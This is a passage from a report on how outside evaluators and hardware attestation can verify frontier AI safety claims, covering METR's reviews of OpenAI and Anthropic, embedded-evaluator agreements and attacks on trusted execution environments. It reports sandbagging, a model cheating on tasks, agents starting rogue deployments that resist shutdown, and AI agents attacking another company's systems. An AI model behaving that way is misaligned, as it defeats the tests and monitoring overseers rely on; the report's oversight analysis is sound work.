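Marking rules can also change a model's score. The testing company Artificial Analysis initially rejected some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers because of how they were worded. When it began accepting the phrase "The best answer is A", the overall score of Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, while that of the larger Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. An attester who sees the scores without the transcripts could not find an error like this.

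### Choosing which results to publish

Correctly graded scores still mislead if the developer publishes only the best ones. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, found that LMArena let developers test several versions of a model privately before release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

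Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was normal statistical noise. But a developer can still gain from that noise by keeping only the highest score. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a developer submitted ten identical copies and kept the best score, that score would overstate the model's true level by about 17 points on average.

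LMArena estimated a smaller advantage, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage would disappear as new votes arrived. It also said any developer could test versions privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024. In response to the criticism, it planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the resulting scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes.

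New votes are a good way to correct an inflated score on a live leaderboard, but most safety tests have no equivalent. If a developer tests ten candidate models for dangerous behaviour and releases the one with the best score, that score will tend to be too favourable, though the choice may be sensible. The attester should test the chosen model again with new questions and report that result. Singh and colleagues also recommend permanently publishing the score of every submitted version and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

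The attester may also lack full control over its own report. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that needing approval did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Running the tests or reviewing them

In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss instead of repeating it. Anyone can retrain a model with downloadable weights, so OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. OpenAI said it asked outsiders only for a review because the fine-tuning took so many resources.

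METR first received test transcripts, an early draft of OpenAI's paper, and a detailed description of the training data and tasks (METR, 2025). The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. METR then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's tally adds up to eight. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether OpenAI classed a model as having "High" capability. METR asked for further checks on the test. OpenAI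 fixed faults that had inflated scores, reran the test on all the models and added training data closer to the test's questions.

This work was useful, and an outsider testing only the finished model might have missed those faults. But OpenAI did not disclose its danger thresholds for biological and chemical risks, so METR could not check whether gpt-oss was below them. OpenAI said it had set the thresholds internally in advance, but it did not disclose the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. METR also made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

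The two approaches therefore have different weaknesses:

| | METR's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's review of the gpt-oss tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the model | METR | OpenAI |
| What METR learned directly | How the model behaved on METR's tasks | How OpenAI designed its tests, and how o4-mini answered |
| Main strength | METR could find the cheating itself | METR could improve expensive tests before the release |
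| What METR took on trust | The model behind the connection, and OpenAI's other test scores | OpenAI's runs and final scores, and its judgement that the model was below the threshold |

A review can draw on information that querying a model would not provide. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it saw an unredacted version and a draft internal critique, and interviewed key employees, according to METR (2025). Ideally, an attester should both test the model and review this kind of internal information. METR did both for Anthropic in 2026, according to its *Updates* page. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September and reviewed two sections of the company's risk report in October and November.

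### Why a pass is harder to certify than a fail

Suppose a model "fails" if a test finds a dangerous ability and "passes" otherwise. One well-documented case of the model succeeding at a test task can establish a fail. The attester still has to rule out cheating, leaked answers and faulty scoring, but it can examine the transcript and repeat the task.

A pass is a claim about every prompt, tool and budget that a future user might try, but the attester has tried only some of them. Repeating those tests cannot rule out a better prompt that the attester did not think of. Even for the exact setup tested, 300 runs without a success rule out only a success rate above 1%, with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for randomly checked training segments. At a 1% rate, a million similar requests would still produce about 10,000 successes.

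The developer's incentives make mistaken passes more likely than mistaken fails to go uncorrected. A developer that receives a mistaken fail will probably look for the error and show it to the attester, but it has much less reason to look for an error in a pass.

A model may also conceal an ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes sandbagging as one way a model that recognises a test could appear less dangerous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse behaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

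An attester should therefore certify that it did not find an ability under stated conditions, rather than that the model lacks the ability.

### When a true result expires

A correct test result can stop applying to a model without anyone having made a mistake. Further training can add abilities or make the model less likely to refuse requests. A new version of a filter may block fewer dangerous requests, and a developer may let some customers use the model without the filter. Tools can change a result even when the weights stay the same, because a model that could not complete a task from memory may be able to complete it with a search engine and the ability to run code.

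A certificate that covers attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens, because longer ones seemed too expensive, also becomes less useful once prices fall and many people can afford attempts of 100 million tokens.

Models with downloadable weights are a particularly hard case because the developer can't recall the weights or prevent further training. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that an attacker would have limited resources. METR noted that it had not been asked to consider cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and releasing the new weights for others to build on. The original weights would still match their fingerprint, but the finding about what attackers could do with them might no longer hold.

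An expiry date alone would not deal with these changes, so a certificate should also list the events that end it, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

### What a certificate should state

| Entry | What the attester should write |
| --- | --- |
| Model fingerprint | A hash of the tested weights, who calculated it, and whether anyone has compared it with the released model |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, safeguards, reasoning effort, and the token and time limits for each task |
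| Attempts made | The number of runs and retries, every version tested, and how the attester treated cheating and technical faults |
| Results withheld | Tests or findings left out, the reason, and who decided |
| Limits | Abilities not tested, the success rate that the sample could not rule out, who had seen the questions, and any signs that the model recognised the test |
| Expiry conditions | A final date, and the changes to the model, safeguards, tools or affordable computation that end the finding sooner |

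Some of this information may be too dangerous to publish, such as prompts that draw out instructions for making a weapon. The attester can describe these in general terms and give the details to a regulator. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the results with a measure of how easily models recognise each test as a test, which would make the entry on limits more informative.

An attester that ran the tests can complete much of the table from its own records. If it used a remote connection, it can't calculate the fingerprint itself, and it won't know how many other versions the developer tested privately. It should attribute those entries to the developer, with wording such as "the developer states that it tested no other version". A relying party should give them no more weight than any other statement by the developer, unless the attester was able to search the developer's internal records.

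## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 several leading AI companies let outsiders search some of their internal records. These embedded evaluators work for another organisation but have access to the company's systems and staff. They could find a failed test that the developer left out of its report, or a version of the model that nobody mentioned. An outsider with a remote connection has almost no chance of finding either. The company keeps custody of the records, decides which ones the evaluators can open, and often has a say in what they can publish.

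### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, a month before METR began a pilot with four companies. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how often it has to take the company's word.

| Level | Access and assumptions | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
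| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does not depend on the company's honesty | All of that, and whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

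Suppose a company states that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring and test one of the monitors. At the second, the auditor could also search the monitoring records and ask engineers whether the records match the description. At the fourth, the auditor would have to establish that no agent was running on a cluster the monitors didn't cover.

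Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for technical and organisational reasons, and they want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early trials. Much of the technical difficulty is probably in accounting for every relevant chip and model, because the methods for doing so are mostly untested. The organisational difficulty is that a company would have to let outsiders pursue any line of inquiry, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to do.

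Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. This access could include model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. If some material is too sensitive to share widely, a few members of the audit team could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. If they relied on an AI summary, the auditor would also need to know who controlled the system.

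### The main arrangements of 2026

| | METR's pilot with four companies | Anthropic's third tier, with METR | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how companies used and monitored them | Office space, company hardware, and internal systems roughly as open as they are to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Relevant code, data and training results, and the ability to query unfinished versions of models |
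| Duration | An assessment window from 16 February to 16 March | No announced end date | Four months, with no announced start date |
| Exclusions | No clear standard for what companies had to share | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
| Redaction | Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves | Only within narrow categories that the parties fixed in advance | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
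| Publication | Companies could not veto the final report but could leave the pilot silently | No veto, and METR may dispute redactions in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, with a special rule for what it learns from staff |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI and did not depend on a product launch, so METR could repeat it regularly, and it tentatively planned the next one for late 2026.

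METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public details that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the public report. OpenAI did have the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each company could also leave without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If five companies had joined and one had left after reading a damning private report, the public would have seen a report on four companies and not known about the fifth. Readers cannot tell whether this happened. Even if it didn't, each company could see its results before deciding whether to appear in the public report, much like a developer that tests ten models privately and publishes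 one score.

METR disclosed other compromises. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices would make a published statement false. But they all favour the companies, so the full private findings were probably somewhat less flattering than the public ones.

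### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights, plus access like an employee's.

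SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. For now, anyone relying on the review should be wary of inferring anything from SecureBio's silence on a topic, because they cannot know whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval. METR, in the third tier, can at least say that it disagrees with a redaction, so its silence is more informative.

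According to Clubic, Anthropic's staff are supposed to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team is separate from METR's other projects at Anthropic, and researchers on those projects cannot see its work. This separation reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means two METR reports about Anthropic may be based on quite different evidence.

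Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR's team because evaluators may also work for its competitors. This could matter for compute certificates. If Anthropic treats the number of parameters as part of the architecture, the team could count chip-hours but could not check the result against the 6ND formula. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them.

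Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because the banks understand their own risks better than any outsider can. It admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator.

The week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One Reuters source said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

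### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on superintelligence.

Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on models after their main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping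 OpenAI monitor and debug training.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It can query saved versions of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run, which should make its findings about that run fairly complete. However, the agreement for the first phase does not cover smaller runs, so a clean result would provide little evidence about them.

Goodfire's work is the least like an attestation. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the work looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a relying party gains less from it than from an assessor whose main job is to inform the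 public.

Critics argue that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and chose credible partners.

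OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI and publish two reports, which will include the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad, but Apollo may struggle to verify this because it cannot see what OpenAI withholds.

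The list of approved employees is a serious limitation. If five people in a research staff of 1,000 know about a problem, and OpenAI picks 50 people at random to speak to Apollo, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five is on the list. If OpenAI wanted to hide the problem, it could leave all five off. Apollo can suggest people to add, but it has to know whom to ask for.

If an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Apollo therefore cannot serve as a confidential channel for someone who fears retaliation.

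### What Apollo can publish from conversations

Apollo may publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's attestation is not a third-party attestation, because OpenAI is the developer.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo has access to the monitoring records and finds a gap that week, it can publish the outage as its own finding, although OpenAI may still ask it to redact confidential details. If Apollo has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI confirms the outage, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

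The rule has some merit, because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened or be repeating a rumour, and publishing an error could unfairly damage the company. A formal statement is also more useful than a remark in a corridor, because it would be harder for OpenAI to disown later.

Still, the rule gives the company being evaluated a say in whether evidence against it becomes public. Wirecard's auditor made a similar mistake when it asked Wirecard to clear up the trustee's denial. Apollo is in a better position because it can tell readers that OpenAI refused. Readers should take a refusal on an important point seriously, even though OpenAI might have an innocent reason, such as confidentiality.

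Asking for a statement could also expose the source. If only three approved employees knew about the outage, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it, and employees who realise this may say less.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside assessment of a leading AI company so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Rapid acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

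Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project began before the embedded evaluators arrived in October and was separate from their work. The count of six METR employees in the third tier is therefore not the number of people who worked on this assessment.

Anthropic gave METR measurements from its main training runs and from reinforcement learning, along with the amount of training compute it used in each area. It also shared test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future models, and its analyses of the acceleration. METR interviewed the employees responsible.

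Most METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. That range is a judgement about all the evidence, on which the team still disagreed, not a statistical confidence interval.

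One important piece of evidence was an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, and METR calculated a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate.

Including unreleased models changed this estimate substantially. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier estimate that left out the most recent internal models was about 1.7. He thinks someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump.

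METR identified three of the unreleased models only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic supplied these codenames, and METR understood that the company used different ones internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Anthropic later releases one of these models, outsiders will need the company's help to match it to METR's findings.

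METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though Anthropic's compute may still have been growing. If a company trebles its training compute every year, that growth may explain steady improvement in its models, but it cannot explain a sudden doubling in the speed of progress.

This is one of the few outside findings about a leading developer's training compute to come from internal records. But it concerns a change in the growth rate, not the number of FLOP used to train any model, so a regulator could not use it to check whether a particular model had crossed a legal threshold.

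METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but it thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR does not think any of them could explain why it has lasted.

The employees' own reports are less convincing. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average. Overall progress had only doubled. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, but people also find it hard to judge their own productivity. METR warned that the reports were difficult to interpret.

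METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as Anthropic provided more detailed information. An assessor with a week of access might have published one of the earlier views. Even after 11 weeks, METR could not rule out changing its view again after reading another document.

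METR's overall estimate might also be too low if some growth rates rose further in recent months. It might be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or because the index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check.

### What the redactions cost readers

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report, but it can redact the embedded team's work only in categories fixed in advance. The November report may therefore not be a good guide to how open the embedded team's reports will be.

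METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secrets they protected.

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish wrote that a full explanation of the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

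The argument for redaction is reasonable for some of the evidence, since a description of a more efficient training method could help a competitor. But the argument could cover almost anything that explains why Anthropic is moving quickly, which was the subject of the assessment, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in interpreting it broadly. Readers can't judge whether Anthropic did so without seeing the redacted passages.

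METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts could have proposed their own interpretations or compared it with evidence from elsewhere if they had seen it. They have little evidence to examine for the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

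The redactions made it harder for others to judge how likely METR was to be wrong, and so how much weight to give its conclusions, although they did not make METR more likely to be wrong. Readers who already trust METR lose relatively little, but a rival government that suspects METR of being too close to Anthropic has almost no way to check whether that suspicion is right.

A company could lessen this problem without publishing its secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary. A second evaluator could also review the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules. If it independently reached a similar estimate, readers would have more reason to believe both, even without seeing the evidence.

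### The public and private versions of a report

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

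The two versions differed partly in wording. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

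The public statement was defensible because the estimate of 1.97 was below two. But the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap, so an attester could not have certified the statement, just as it could not certify a FLOP estimate whose range includes a legal threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

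An outsider could not have found this discrepancy from the public version alone. Redaction had seemed less of a problem a year earlier, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that report's redactions justified on balance.

A company can also publish a report that its reviewer finds unconvincing. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions, among other problems. None of the publication rights in the 2026 arrangements would require a company to correct such a report. Anthropic later gave METR 11 weeks of access to its data. After METR published its findings in November,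 McCandlish said the company would release its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

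## Attestation by the chips themselves

An evaluator inside an AI company still relies mostly on records that the company's own staff and software produced. Remote attestation adds evidence signed by the processor, using a key that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. In 2025, however, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from servers. They needed physical access to the servers, which a developer with its own data centre already has.

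### How a chip signs a statement

Intel and AMD both sell server processors with a trusted execution environment, or protected environment. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes how attestation works on them:

1. The maker gives each chip a secret at manufacture, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The maker also issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
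2. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the version of its own firmware. The software can add data of its own, such as a test score, or a random number from the attester to show that the report is new.
4. The attester checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expected.

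If everything matches, a genuine chip loaded exactly that software. But the software may not measure the right thing. If a program counts the operations in a training run but ignores 8-bit arithmetic, the chip will sign the total and every check will succeed, although the total could be far too low. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program, which isn't always possible. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines without the source code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses such machines. A customer can confirm that the intended firmware is running, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

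Because each signed report covers only one chip, the developer in the earlier worked example could supply genuine reports from its 20,000 declared chips and none from the 12,500 undeclared ones. A report also doesn't show where the machine is or who controls it, as Sakurai points out.

### Signed records of training

A compute certificate has to connect the computation to a particular model. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a small training platform that produces a signed record for this purpose. The developer submits its data, starting model and settings. The platform runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record containing the hashes and a description of the software used. Anyone who has the trained model can later hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record.

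In tests on a computer with one consumer graphics card, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The platform also detected unauthorised changes to the recorded files. It could not detect biased or deliberately harmful data, because a hash only identifies a file.

In this system the platform signs the record, not a chip, so a relying party has to trust whoever runs the platform. To prevent tampering, Vandendriessche and colleagues allow only pre-approved kinds of training and don't let developers run their own code. Frontier developers change their training code all the time, so they could hardly work that way. Chip attestation could remove this restriction, because the measurement would identify whatever code the developer chose to run. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding it later. They mention Atlas, a research system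 that already uses Intel's protected environment to record training, but they criticise most systems of this kind for assuming that chips with a history of weaknesses provide near-perfect protection.

The record would also help an attester decide which earlier computation counts towards the total. It includes a hash of the starting model, so the attester can see that a run began from previously trained weights and ask for the record of the run that produced them. Vandendriessche and colleagues have not yet automated linking the records.

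*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using signed records to decide which models a company lets into its systems. Software would check the records' claims about a model's data, code, settings and hardware, then admit the model, block it or hold it for human review. The paper is four pages long and reports no measurements. Its list of claims includes the type of chip and the start and end times of the run, but not the number of chips, so an attester could not calculate FLOP from it. Some entries, including the type of chip, would appear only as hashes, so an attester could confirm a value the developer supplies but could not read it directly from the record.

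The FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") proposals would move the counting onto the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would have access to all the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and could sign claims about them.

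The guarantee processors could then combine their claims. If 20,000 chips each recorded 3.1×10^21 FLOP for the same model, the total would be 6.2×10^25. The processors could sign a statement that the model used less than 10^26 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. Nobody would have to estimate utilisation, which cloud providers often can't measure.

Such receipts could also support a claim that nobody had trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips. Chips outside the set, which at first would include every chip already sold, would produce no receipts, so the attester would still need compute accounting to check for work done on them.

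Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip if it goes three months without a firmware update. That goes well beyond attestation, since whoever controlled the updates could shut down the chips.

### Private tests on private weights

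Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025, *Attestable Audits*) built a system for private tests like those the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes. It keeps both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions inside a protected environment.

The environment first creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation, then use the key to send in the encrypted weights and test. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Customers later use the model through another protected environment, which runs only weights that match the logged hash.

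This would make it much harder to test one version of a model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. It also helps keep a certificate current, because any further training changes the hash.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each to save memory.

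| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor, no protection | GPU, no protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of each weight | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protected test cost about 48 times as much as one on a GPU. The protection itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the unprotected processor. At 1.84 tokens a second, the protected test would take more than a year and a half to generate 100 million tokens, the point at which Claude Mythos Preview was still improving in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

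Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025, though, Nvidia's protection for the H100 did not extend across several GPUs, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example takes up 800 gigabytes, which would require at least ten H100s. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support protection across several GPUs.

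Compression also matters because the signed score applies only to the compressed model. The environment can do the compression itself and sign a statement that the compressed weights came from the original ones, but this doesn't show that the two models behave alike. The compressed model scored about seven percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model, partly because the two had different limits on input length. In a test for dangerous abilities, a gap like that could let the compressed model pass when the original would fail.

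Only a single combined result leaves the environment, which protects the secrets but hides the transcripts. An attester who saw only one number would not have known how much METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. The test code could search for cheating, but only for kinds that somebody had anticipated. A protected environment therefore suits a fixed set of sealed questions better than open-ended testing, in which the evaluator reads the answers and changes its prompts.

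### Attacks by someone who has the machine

These systems work only if the machine's owner can't access the signing keys or change what happens inside the protected environment. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks showing that current servers do not guarantee this.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | They extracted a key that signs attestations for SGX, one of Intel's protected environments |
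| Battering RAM | Under €50 | They got into protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | They extracted signing keys from newer Intel servers and produced false attestations that passed every check |

Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for attacks like WireTap at around $170,000, so only wealthy attackers had seemed a threat. But WireTap's equipment could come from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could now carry out such an attack. Another attack, Battering RAM, leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with colleagues at the University of Birmingham.

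All three attacks depend on a weakness in how these servers encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can tell when data repeats. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided this weakness, but it protected at most 512 megabytes, too little to hold a large AI model. Newer servers protect a terabyte.

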